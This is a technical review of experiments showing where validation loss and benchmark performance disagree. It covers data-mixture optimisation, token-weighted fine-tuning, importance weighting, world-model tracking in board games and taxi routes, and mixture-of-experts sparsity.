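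To fit the five constants, the researchers did five training runs, varying one source's data from a third to three times its starting amount and keeping the rest fixed. Because M_i was the same in all five runs, the fit can't separate k_i from α_i, which matters when extrapolating to larger budgets. The method still worked well at its stated aim. Across four models and three data budgets, its perplexity was on average only 0.66% higher than that of the best mixture found by trying 21.

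They then applied it to Orca, a fine-tuning collection that combines four older ones, and tested the models on exam questions (AGIEval), commonsense (HellaSwag) and safety (the average of a toxicity test and a truthfulness test). Each cell gives the average perplexity on held-out Orca data, then the average test score.

| Mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 1.790 / 46.5 | 1.668 / 57.2 | 1.666 / 60.3 |
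| Equal tokens per source | 1.796 / 45.9 | 1.666 / 56.5 | 1.666 / 60.9 |
| Equal examples per source | 1.763 / 45.9 | 1.644 / 54.5 | 1.649 / 61.8 |
| Optimised shares | 1.795 / 45.9 | 1.643 / 54.8 | 1.649 / 60.3 |

On the 70B model, the two mixtures with the lowest perplexity had the lowest scores, and the mixture with the highest perplexity had the best score. On the 32B model, two mixtures tied for the lowest perplexity. One of them had the best score, and the other tied for the worst.

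These reversals are smaller than they look. On the 70B model, the perplexities correspond to losses that differ by at most 0.015. Nearly all the difference in scores comes from safety, where the original mixture scored 51.1 and the optimised one 44.3. Across the other two tests, the original averaged 60.3 and the optimised one 60.1. The table also has one score per mixture, with no estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

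Li, Liu and Xing attribute the disagreement to differences between the validation set and the tests. They had divided Orca by source, and each source contains many tasks, so a lower loss on one source is weak evidence of improvement in any particular skill. This fits the safety result, since the division does not separate out toxicity or truthfulness. They advise defining the sources by skill and making the validation data resemble the eventual tests.

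They had done this with Tulu 3, a collection divided into six skills. The optimised mixture had the lowest perplexity on all three models and the best test average on two of them. On Qwen it scored 68.0, just behind the best mixture's 68.5. But perplexity poorly predicted how the remaining mixtures would rank on the tests. On Qwen, the mixture with the original proportions had the second-lowest perplexity and the lowest score, 64.4, more than three points below either equal-weight mixture.

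Validation loss could also be misleading when the validation data matched the skill being tested. On the 70B model, the optimised mixture lowered perplexity on precise instruction following from 2.167 to 2.056, but the score on IFEval, a test of that skill, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. The mixture had increased this skill's share of the data from 2% to 16%, which meant repeating examples, and Li, Liu and Xing suggest that the model overfitted to them. But ordinary overfitting would have raised the held-out loss, which fell. The model may have learned features that this dataset's training and held-out examples share but IFEval lacks. Repetition alone doesn't explain the drop either, because the equal-weight mixtures also increased this skill's share. They lowered the 70B model's IFEval score to about 46 but raised Qwen's from 57.7 to more than 61.

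Loss is a better guide to benchmark scores when the mixtures differ more. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, pretrained a GPT-2 model with each of seven mixing methods and tested the results on nine benchmarks. Perplexity ranged from 3.09 to 4.51, a difference in loss of 0.38, which is 25 times the range in the Orca experiment on the 70B model. The four methods with the lowest perplexity also had the four highest average scores, from 36.5% to 37.9%. The only reversals involved RegMix, which had the worst perplexity (4.51) but scored 35.7%, slightly above the 35.4% of both uniform sampling (perplexity 4.13) and Data Mixing Law (4.50). Those gaps of 0.3 percentage points could easily be noise.

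### Translation quality that fell as cross-entropy improved

An earlier study had shown that measuring the loss on the task itself doesn't always solve the problem. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining to translate. They measured cross-entropy on held-out translations, which is a task loss, and the quality of the translations that the model wrote itself. Their main quality measure was BLEU:

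BLEU = brevity penalty × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

P_n is the fraction of n-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in a human reference translation, and the penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short.

When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, more pretraining steadily improved both BLEU and cross-entropy. The exception was English-to-French translation after pretraining on only one language (English, German or Romanian) and fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, BLEU fluctuated or fell while cross-entropy kept improving. COMET, another measure of translation quality, followed the same pattern as BLEU. BLEU's brevity penalty for short translations never applied, so its scores fell because the wording matched the references less well.

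Isik and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment between the pretraining data and the task, and they define an alignment score from the share of each language:

A = P_s × P_d + 0.7 P_s + 0.8 P_d

P_s and P_d are the shares of the source and destination languages in the pretraining data. An even mixture of English and French scores 1 for English-to-French translation, English alone scores 0.7, and German alone scores 0. But a low score doesn't predict the breakdown, since models pretrained only on French or only on Romanian also score 0 for English-to-German translation, and their BLEU improved smoothly with more pretraining.

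Cross-entropy was still useful for comparing some of the pretraining sets. The even mixture of English and French beat English alone on both cross-entropy and BLEU. But cross-entropy would have misled a developer who had only the English data and was deciding whether to keep pretraining on it. It is unclear why the two measures disagreed. Because cross-entropy is computed with teacher forcing, it may miss mistakes that build up when the model writes a whole translation itself.

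### Weighting tokens by the model's own confidence

Supervised fine-tuning normally applies the same cross-entropy loss to every token of the example answers. Each token's update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so the least likely tokens have the most influence. Some of these tokens contain new information, but others are arbitrary choices of wording or mistakes in the example.

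Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) reduces the influence of unlikely tokens by multiplying each token's loss by p, the model's current probability for that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived it by treating fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. In this view, ordinary fine-tuning gives a reward of 1/p for matching the example. This reward becomes very large for unlikely tokens, and multiplying by p cancels it. Each update treats the weight p as a constant, and p times the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p, so DFT in effect maximises the average probability of the correct tokens instead of their average log probability.

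Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, does the reverse by giving the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows how strongly each method raises the correct token's logit.

| Probability of the correct token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| DFT, p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
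| Focal loss, (1 − p)³ | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the formulas for two related methods, TALR and EAFT. TALR weights each token in proportion to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss. This equals p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so TALR has the same form as DFT when τ is 1. Larger values of τ make the weights more even. EAFT bases the weight on the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. It therefore reduces the weight of tokens where the model is already sure of its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

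TrimSFT, from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, reduces the weight of both very easy and very hard tokens. It computes the gap Δ between the correct token's logit and the highest other logit, and sets the weight to

w = exp(−(Δ − m)² / 2τ²)

With the paper's settings of m = 1.5 and τ = 0.8, the weight is 1 when the correct token is about 4.5 times as probable as the most probable alternative. It falls to 0.17 when the two are equally probable, and almost to zero when the correct token is about 150 times as probable (a log-probability gap of 5).

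Jia and colleagues used each method to fine-tune six models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Focal loss | DFT | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 14.6 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 31.8 |
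| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.4 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 17.1 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 28.4 | 29.0 |

Wu and colleagues had found gains of similar size with 100,000 examples. On Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the ordinary loss only to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B then reached 32.0%, compared with 17.0% when the loss covered all tokens and 32.8% with a loss equivalent to DFT. Jia and colleagues tested each half of their method separately on the same model. With m and τ both set to 1, accuracy on MATH500 was 66.0% when they down-weighted only hard tokens and 28.8% when they down-weighted only easy tokens. In the second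 case, hard tokens accounted for 72% of the gradient.

Ignoring unlikely tokens works badly when the model has learned little about the subject, because those are the tokens it needs to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Li, Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math 7B gave the correct tokens of mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81, and the DFT-like loss produced better results than the ordinary loss. On medical reasoning the average was about 0.5, and the two losses performed about equally well. On puzzles about letters drawn with text characters it was about 0.01, and the ordinary loss performed better.

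### Better answers with a higher ordinary loss

The studies of DFT and TrimSFT evaluate the methods by accuracy, so the evidence about ordinary loss is indirect, but it suggests that the loss rises. Hu and colleagues show that DFT, if fully optimised, would put all the probability on the most common next token. In the earlier example with A at 60% and B at 40%, the ratio of the model's probability for A to its probability for B grows by a factor of 1.5 with each complete round of optimisation. After ten rounds from an even start, the model gives A 98% and B 2%, and its ordinary loss is 1.64, compared with the best possible 0.67. Real training takes small steps and stops long before this end point, but it moves in the same direction. Hu and colleagues also found that DFT made the model's predictions far more certain than ordinary fine-tuning did.

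Wu and colleagues also found that DFT increased the number of training tokens with very high probability and the number with very low probability. *PriFT* (2026) follows the tokens of one training example and finds the same split. Many tokens that start out likely soon approach a probability of 1, while many unlikely ones stay near 0. Cross-entropy penalises the drops in probability much more than it rewards the gains. If one token falls from 0.1 to 0.001, about 44 others have to rise from 0.9 to 0.999 to offset the added loss. A developer choosing between these models by validation loss could therefore easily pick the one with half the accuracy.

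Some of DFT's advantage may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. Wu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If each token in a 300-token solution has a 0.5% chance of being a fatal mistake, the model has a 22% chance of finishing without one. Reducing the chance per token to 0.1% raises this to 74%. More certain predictions or a lower temperature could produce that improvement without the model understanding mathematics any better.

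The results of Li, He and colleagues support this suspicion. They fine-tuned models with the ordinary loss, froze them, and added small controls that could strengthen, weaken or reverse the changes made by fine-tuning. They trained these controls only to make the model's predictions more certain, without using the correct tokens. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B then averaged 37.8% on mathematics, five points above DFT. Evidently, the model had learned useful things from the ordinary loss that didn't show in its answers because its predictions were too uncertain. Comparing each fine-tuned model at its own best temperature would show how much of DFT's advantage remains.

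### Do the weights wear off?

Statisticians have long used weights to correct for unrepresentative data, a method called importance weighting. If a kind of example makes up 10% of the data but 50% of the target population, each example of that kind gets a weight of 5. In general, an example's weight is q(x)/p(x), its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the data. The weighted average loss then equals the expected loss on the target population.

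Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of this correction can fade in neural networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 passes over 10,000 images, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". By the end, there was no clear relationship between the weights and how often it did so. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation. The weights' effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the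 Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) later repeated the image experiments with consistent results.

The explanation applies to data that the model can classify perfectly. The loss on a correctly classified example is then roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one. A weight w changes this to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

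so even a weight of 256 only shifts the margin by 5.5. With enough training the margins grow without limit, and a fixed shift stops mattering. For simple linear models, earlier theory shows that the boundary between the classes settles in a position that depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the formal analysis to deep networks. Consistent with this account, Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some of their effect when training also penalised large parameters, which limits how far the margins can grow.

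A language model trained for one or two passes is usually nowhere near this state. Similar contexts continue in different ways, so the model can't predict every token with certainty unless it memorises the text, and one pass is rarely enough for that. Li and Jiang's chess models, for example, still had validation losses above 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later theory in which weights do matter when training stops after a finite number of steps. Jia and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments confirm this. They trained every model for a single pass on the same examples, and changing only the weights moved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B from 3.3% to 31.8%.

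Fading is more likely when a small source makes up a large share of the mixture. In the optimised Tulu 3 mixture for the 70B model, the instruction-following examples appeared nearly eight times as often as in the original. If the model has already memorised such examples, repeating them changes its predictions very little, so the source contributes a smaller share of the gradient than of the data.

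## Predicting the next step without tracking the state

Li and Jiang think their over-weighted chess model lost track of the board, even though it predicted moves better than before. A model can predict accurately while tracking the state poorly. Researchers have trained models that nearly always predict a legal next step in a board game or a taxi route but fail when the game or route departs from the usual pattern. In most of these experiments the validation loss didn't reveal the fault, but in one, the model with the lower loss tracked the state worse.

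### Why the next step is a weak test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one seventh makes a legal move unless the column it picks is full, and more than 99% of possible positions have no full column. If the players choose columns at random, the model's loss in positions with no full column is ln 7, or about 1.95. No model could do better in those positions, because counting the discs doesn't help to predict a random choice.

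Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the states and rules if and only if it correctly identifies the possible next steps after every valid history. Being nearly right guarantees very little. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states have some continuation that is possible from only one of them, but it may be long. One pair of Connect 4 positions has the same legal next moves, and the shortest sequence that is legal from only one of them has four moves. Some sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

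Players' habits also make moves easier to predict. In the starting-square test from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, a model trained on 200,000 games completed the move legally 97.7% of the time when given the piece the player actually moved, but only 91.9% of the time when given another piece that could have moved. The board is the same in both cases, but people seldom play the moves tested in the second.

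In that study, loss and state tracking improved together as the amount of training data increased. When the training set grew from 15,000 games to 50,000 and then 200,000, perplexity fell from 23.6 to 11.6 to 7.7, and legal completions for the other piece rose from 65.5% to 85.8% to 91.9%. Loss is a less reliable guide to tracking when models are trained on different kinds of data, because on some data, predicting from habit lowers loss much more than tracking does.

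### Othello: tournament games and random games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A model given only the list of moves has to compute these colour changes to determine which moves are legal.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained the same eight-layer transformer on two sets of Othello games. One had about 140,000 tournament games, with a fifth held out for validation, and the other had 20 million training games of random legal moves. On held-out games, the tournament model's most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-game model. Memorising games can't explain the random-game model's low error rate, which rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked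 one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on the tournament model (about six per board) and 1.7% wrong on the random-game model (about one per board). On an untrained model it got about 25% wrong.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model, because the result depends on the type of probe and on what it is trained to predict. The probes above were small neural networks, and simpler linear ones got at least 20% of squares wrong even on the random-game model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) brought the error of linear probes below 10% by having them predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether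 it was black (recounted in Yuan and Søgaard, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, either. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered a model's activations until the probe read one square differently, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the unaltered model's predictions had 2.68 errors on average, and the altered model's had 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which is good evidence that the model chooses moves from its internal board.

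The two models were trained on different numbers of games as well as different kinds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven designs on equal numbers of tournament and random games. With 20,000 games of each kind, all seven made fewer illegal moves after training on tournament games. For GPT-2, an early transformer language model, the illegal-move rate was 17.7% with tournament games and 26.8% with random ones. The order reversed only with the full datasets, where the rates were 5.6% and less than 0.1%. Training on random games evidently leads to good tracking only when there are very many of them.

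Each model was also tested on its own kind of game, which gave it an advantage. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the error rate of the GPT-2 model trained on all the tournament games rose from 5.6% to 28.1%. If the second move were as reliable as the first, at most about 11% of pairs would contain an illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two models on less familiar positions by letting each model play whole games and sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, the tournament model's share of fully legal games fell from 100% to 66%. About 45% of 60-move games would contain a replacement at that rate, so roughly three quarters of those games included an illegal move from the model. With a 10% chance, only 5% of the tournament model's games were fully legal. The random-game model stayed at 97% or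 above at both rates.

The two models' validation losses don't show which model is better, because random moves are harder to predict than tournament moves. In a position with eight legal moves, the lowest possible average loss on a random choice is ln 8, or 2.08. If strong players would choose equally among three of the eight, the lowest possible loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The tournament model could easily have the lower loss on its own games while tracking the board worse.

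Tracking the board also lowers the loss more directly on the random games. As *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* points out, their moves are chosen uniformly from the valid ones, so a model only has to learn which moves are legal. A model trained on tournament games can also lower its loss by learning which moves strong players prefer. The tournament model's validation loss didn't reveal its weak tracking, but the experiment doesn't show that lowering the loss made the tracking worse.

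### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by compass directions from one intersection to the next. They used three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. The starts and destinations of the shortest routes came from real taxi rides. For each kind of route, the researchers kept whichever of two model sizes did better on held-out data.

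All three models scored well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted directions were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs.

The researchers then designed two tests of more than the next direction. The first uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, so any continuation that is possible after one must be possible after the other. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair failed if any direction in those continuations had a probability of 1% or less after the second route.

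The second test takes two routes that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are possible after the first route but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as possible only after the first route. Precision is the share of the continuations the model separates this way that really are possible only after the first.

| Training routes | Legal next direction | Same state recognised | Different states, precision | Different states, recall |
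|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model passed the same-state test every time when the researchers compared only the next direction, but half the time when they compared full continuations. GPT-4, then a leading language model, showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every fully specified puzzle but passed a version of the same-state test only 21% of the time.

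The same-state test is strict, because a model fails if a direction has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. Detours give more practical evidence. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's direction with the legal one it ranked lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the model still completed a valid route.

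| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes would include at least one. About a third of all routes failed, which suggests that almost any detour made the route fail.

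Even the random-walk model had not learned the real map. Vafa and colleagues collected 6,400 of its routes and used an algorithm to draw a map from them, adding false streets only when the real ones could not explain a route. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one.

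Random walks show a model places, and ways of reaching them, that an efficient driver would avoid. Weak players' games may do the same in chess. The random-walk model also had more data than the shortest-route model (91 million sequences against 2.9 million) and more parameters (1.5 billion against 89 million). But the model trained on traffic routes, with 31 million sequences and 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than the shortest-route model, so the variety of the random walks probably accounts for most of the difference.

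Which model has the lower loss depends on the validation set. On held-out shortest routes, the shortest-route model would almost certainly have the lower loss, because it has learned to prefer short routes. It predicts most turns confidently, while each choice between two streets that are equally likely on a random walk adds at least 0.69 to the random-walk model's loss. A developer who validated on shortest routes would therefore choose the model that breaks down at the first detour. On held-out random walks, the ranking would almost certainly reverse, even though both models would again be scored on the same data. This reversal is inferred from how the models behave, not measured.

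### When the loss is computed on the state

Predicting a chess move draws on knowledge of both the board and what players do. Walker and Lyons removed the need for the second in *Chess-World-Model*. Their models read a list of moves and, after each one, predict 75 labels, of which 64 give the contents of the squares and 11 cover such things as whose turn it is, castling rights and move counts. The loss is the average cross-entropy over these labels, so it directly measures how well a model tracks the state of the game.

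Average label accuracy can still be high when most states contain an error. In a first round of training, the smallest transformer, with 3.1 million parameters, got 95.6% of labels right on human games but only 26.0% of whole states. That is an average of 3.3 wrong labels per position. If those errors were spread at random, only about 3% of states would be completely right, so the errors must cluster in certain positions.

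The next table shows the smallest version of each design after full training, ordered by loss on held-out human games. All except the transformer are recurrent models, which keep a summary of the game and update it with each move. Three are simplified versions of other designs in the table.

| Model | Loss | Labels right | Whole states right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 0.042 | 98.6% | 52.0% |
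| Gated DeltaNet | 0.051 | 98.3% | 49.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet, simplified | 0.054 | 98.3% | 47.5% |
| SLiCE | 0.055 | 98.2% | 41.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.057 | 98.1% | 46.4% |
| SLiCE, simplified | 0.121 | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| Transformer | 0.137 | 95.8% | 26.7% |

Loss and whole-state accuracy rank the models in the same order in 19 of the 21 pairs. The clearest exception is at the bottom of the ranking, where Simplified SLiCE has a lower loss than the transformer and gets more labels right, but gets far fewer whole states right. It averages 2.6 wrong labels per position, compared with 3.1 for the transformer, but it gets at least one label wrong in 83% of positions, compared with 73%. A user who needs the exact position would be better off with the transformer. The gap is much too large to come from the choice of test games, although it could change if Walker and Lyons repeated the training from other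 random starting points.

The lowest validation loss and the best whole-state accuracy also tended to come from different training settings. Walker and Lyons tried 108 settings, such as learning rates, for each of 16 combinations of design and size. The same setting was best on both measures in only five of the 16. They report that the disagreements were between nearby settings, and they kept loss as their criterion.

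Unfamiliar games are a harder test, but loss on human games predicted results surprisingly well on random games cut to human length. It correctly ranked the four main designs in 23 of 24 comparisons between models of the same nominal size. It did much worse on uncut random games, which average 328 moves (counting each player's move separately), compared with 69 in the human games. On these, it ranked 8 of 12 pairs wrongly at the two larger sizes.

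Some of those errors have little to do with the pieces. The largest Gated DeltaNet had the second-lowest validation loss but came last on uncut random games, with 61.2% of whole states right. It got both move counters right only 65.9% of the time. If we judge the four largest models only on the 64 squares, loss ranks five of the six pairs correctly. A loss computed on the state is therefore a fairly good guide to tracking when games are about the same length as those in training.

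### Using the history when the state is in the input

A model can rely on history even when its input states the current state. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on records of a program solving logic problems. Each problem asks for true or false values for 50 variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". The program tries a value, works out the consequences and backs up if it finds a contradiction. Each step in the record restates the current state, and whether the program should back up depends only on that state.

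To test whether the model followed this rule, the researchers put the same current state after two different histories. They did this for 28,420 pairs, and the model's most probable action was the same in only 71% of them. This swap is a general way to measure how much a model depends on history. If f is the model's prediction, S the state, and H and H′ two histories drawn independently for that state, then

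average variance of f across histories = ½ × average of (f(S, H) − f(S, H′))²

The result is zero for a model that uses only the state.

Phua and colleagues then trained a second version on the same records with the same loss, but blocked each step from reading earlier steps. Its predictions agreed on every pair, as the design guarantees. When they supplied only the problem and the current state, this version solved 93.4% of problems, while the ordinary transformer solved 4.8%. Another ordinary transformer, trained on 100,000 separate steps without history, solved 93.0%, so the rule is not hard to learn.

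Swapping the history gives better evidence than deleting it that the ordinary model used the wrong information, because the ordinary model had never seen a late step without the earlier ones. With the history left in, the ordinary model solved 16.5%, but the blocked version also solved only 28.9%, even though the history should have made no difference to it. Phua and colleagues attribute the blocked version's low score to long records that put tokens at positions beyond those in training.

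They also derive how much history can lower the loss. If L* is the lowest possible loss for predicting a decision Y, then

L*(S) − L*(S, H) = I(Y; H | S)

The right-hand side is the information that the history adds about the decision once the state is known. When the state determines the decision, this is zero, so using the history can't lower the best achievable loss. But the training loss doesn't prevent a model from relying on the history. Clues in the history that accompany the right decision in the training records will usually do so in held-out records from the same solver, so a model that relies on them can have a low validation loss too. The loss doesn't reveal the fault here, but there is no sign that lowering it causes the fault. One variant of the ordinary model, with extra information about the state in its input, scored 99.1% on recorded steps but solved at most 2% of problems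 when it had to run the search itself.

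## Mixture-of-experts models with lower loss and weaker mathematics

The board-game and taxi-route experiments varied the training data, but changing a model's design can also lower its validation loss and make it worse at step-by-step reasoning. The best evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. When researchers added more sub-networks, the validation loss kept falling, but beyond a certain number the models got worse at school mathematics.

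### Routing and sparsity

Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token's internal representation x (a list of numbers) with the same parameters. Researchers call such a model dense. A mixture-of-experts layer has E feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small router. The router computes a score s_i for each expert, picks the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs with weights g_i:

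y = Σ g_i FFN_i(x), where g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Both sums cover only the chosen experts. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −1.0, and k is 2. The router picks the first two and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two don't process that token. The router learns its scores during training, and an extra term in the training loss penalises sending most tokens to the same few experts.

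A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are those that it uses for one token. The amount of computation depends mainly on the active parameters, so extra experts take up memory but hardly slow the model down. Sparsity is the share of experts that each token leaves unused:

S = (E − k) / E

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained a large family of these models on 125 billion tokens each. The models had 16 layers, 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active experts per token. Their width (the length of x) was 512, 1,024 or 2,048, and the widest had at most 128 experts per layer.

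At the largest width, increasing the number of active experts from 2 to 16 raised the active parameter count from 1.5 billion to 7.1 billion. Each expert therefore accounts for about 0.4 billion parameters across the 16 layers, and the rest of the model for about 0.7 billion. The table uses these figures to estimate how the widest models grow when two experts are active.

| Experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Training tokens per total parameter | Average training tokens per expert |
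|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 billion | 1.5 billion | 75% | 32 | 31 billion |
| 16 | 7.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 87.5% | 18 | 16 billion |
| 32 | 13.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 93.8% | 9 | 8 billion |
| 64 | 26 billion | 1.5 billion | 96.9% | 5 | 4 billion |
| 128 | 52 billion | 1.5 billion | 98.4% | 2.4 | 2 billion |

### More experts and worse mathematics

About a quarter of the training data was mathematical, and most of the rest was web pages and academic papers. Nakamura and colleagues held out 1% of this mixture for validation. They tested the models on trivia (TriviaQA), commonsense (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems).

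Adding experts lowered both training and validation loss throughout when the width and the number of active experts were fixed. Validation loss ranged from roughly 2.3 down to 1.7 across the family of models. As the loss fell, results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved steadily, while results on GSM8K and GSM-Plus improved at first and then got worse.

Nakamura and colleagues plot the decline but don't list each model's scores. Chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the decline. For a model that solves about 32% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and on GSM-Plus, which has 10,552 problems, it is about 0.4 points. The decline also appeared on both tests and for several combinations of width and active experts.

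A developer who chose the number of experts by validation loss would pick the largest. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at every compute budget it tested. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) derives design recommendations from the pretraining loss of about 670 models, but says it is an open question whether they also suit downstream tasks.

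### The loss on mathematics rose too

Nakamura and colleagues also measured the task loss on each test. On the two mathematics tests, it improved and then worsened, much as accuracy did. A developer who had measured cross-entropy on GSM8K answers would therefore have noticed the problem, so the fault was in averaging over a broad mixture, not in using cross-entropy. In Isik and colleagues' translation experiments, by contrast, the task loss kept improving while the translations got worse.

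It is still surprising that the average loss did not reveal the problem when a quarter of the data was mathematical. If the loss on all the mathematical text had risen by 0.10, the loss on everything else would have had to fall by more than 0.033 to compensate. That is possible, but much of the mathematical text was web pages, research writing and code, and the loss on these may also have fallen. Measuring validation loss separately for each source would show how closely held-out text has to resemble the test for its loss to reveal the harm.

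Memorised test material is another possible cause, because the training data included GSM8K's training problems and many synthetic problems derived from them. Nakamura and colleagues removed the main sources of these problems and retrained the models. Accuracy was lower, but it still rose and then declined as the number of experts grew.

### Too little computation or too little data

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that sparse models do too little computation per token for multi-step reasoning. Models with more active experts did better at mathematics than models with fewer, both when training loss was equal and when the number of training tokens per parameter was equal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly dispute the assumption that activating very few experts is enough for tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways.

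Computation per token can't explain the decline by itself, because the width and the number of active experts stayed the same within each series of models. A model with 128 experts did about as much computation per token as one with 8. Too little computation could explain why models with two active experts scored lower overall, but not why their scores fell as experts were added. Using more experts at test time didn't solve the problem either. When Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a model trained with 2 of 128 experts active, single answers sometimes improved, but the original setting was best when the final answer was chosen by a vote over many answers. This test is weak evidence, because the model had never learned to combine more than two experts.

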